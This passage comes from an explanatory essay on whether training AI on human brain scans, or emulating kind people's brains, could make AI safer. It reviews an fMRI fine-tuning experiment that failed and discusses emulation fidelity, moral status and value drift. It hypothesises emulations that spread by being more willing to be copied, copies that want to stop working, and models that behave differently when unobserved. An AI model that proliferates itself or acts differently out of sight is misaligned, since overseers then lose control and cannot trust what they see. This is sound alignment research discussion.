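Karpov and colleagues tested four models in about 450 training runs and found that adding the scans brought no consistent gain in accuracy over training on ETHICS alone. One model improved by 2.5 percentage points on the standard test and 1 point on a harder one, but both gains were within the margin of error. Larger models generally had higher accuracy and BrainScores, but the extra training didn't significantly improve BrainScores. The scores for brain areas linked to moral reasoning and to understanding other minds didn't clearly improve either.

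This is weak evidence against the idea. Because the training failed to make the models more like the brain, the experiment couldn't show whether a more brain-like model would make better moral judgments. The scans were also coarse, the dataset was small, and the network had to predict the whole brain's response from the internal values for a single token. Merlin and Toneva later did improve small language models with fMRI, which suggests that the method might have caused the failure. But their models improved in language skills, and they used scans of people following long stories.

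Even a success would have needed further checks, starting with a control trained on shuffled scans. A model trained on the volunteers' own ratings, which cost almost nothing to collect, would also have been a useful comparison. Accuracy on ETHICS measures how well a model predicts which actions people call wrong, so a model could get every question right and still have no tendency to avoid those actions.

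### Doubts about faithful copies

Even if someone overcame all these problems and built a faithful copy of a kind person, there would still be reasons to hesitate, which also apply to wiring-based emulations.

An emulation might have to be extremely accurate to count as faithful. Small chemical changes can alter someone's personality while leaving them able to think and speak. Alcohol makes many people more reckless, some antidepressants change emotional responses, and sedatives such as benzodiazepines interfere with forming new memories. An emulation with slightly wrong chemistry could be permanently in a similar state. It might pass an hour's interview with the original person's closest friends and still be less patient or sympathetic than that person. The friends might need weeks to notice, and the copy could do a lot of work in that time.

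Values could also drift after a perfect start. Rao reports that Avramidou applied evolutionary theory to this problem. If emulations can be copied, then the traits that lead to more copying will spread, whether or not they are good for anyone. Suppose that 1% of emulations are slightly more willing to be copied, so that their numbers grow 10% faster than the others' in each round of copying. After n rounds, the ratio of these emulations to the rest is

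(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

which passes 1 at the 49th round. With one round a week, they would be the majority in less than a year, even if no single emulation ever changed its mind. Avramidou's answer is that the environment determines which traits spread, and people can shape the environment. They could limit copying, for example, or reward emulations that cooperate with humans. That might work, but it requires the kind of lasting control over powerful AI that emulation was supposed to make less necessary.

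People aren't reliably safe either. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that human values come with aggression and a desire for power, and that people might find it hard to understand a mind running much faster than their own. Choosing kind volunteers helps, but their kindness has only been tested in a world with laws, friends and roughly equal neighbors. The roadmap answers that emulations only have to be safer than the alternatives. This is a fair standard, and the case for emulation then depends on how safe other kinds of AI turn out to be.

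A model with human motivations would also raise a moral problem, because it might mind how people treat it. The LessWrong poster accepts that such models would deserve moral concern, and suggests copying people who would be happy to work hard for a good cause. But if thousands of copies have the volunteers' motives, some of them will probably want to stop, even though the volunteers agreed beforehand.

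The alternatives have also improved since Bostrom made the argument. Language models have learned from text to describe human values in detail and apply them to unfamiliar cases, so copying a brain is no longer necessary to give an AI this knowledge. It is uncertain whether language models would keep acting on those values in situations very different from their training, but it is just as uncertain for models trained on neural activity. Language models are also much cheaper to test. To justify its cost, a model trained on someone's brain activity would have to do better than a language model trained on the same person's writing and choices, including in situations absent from both models' training data, such as choices made when nobody is watching.
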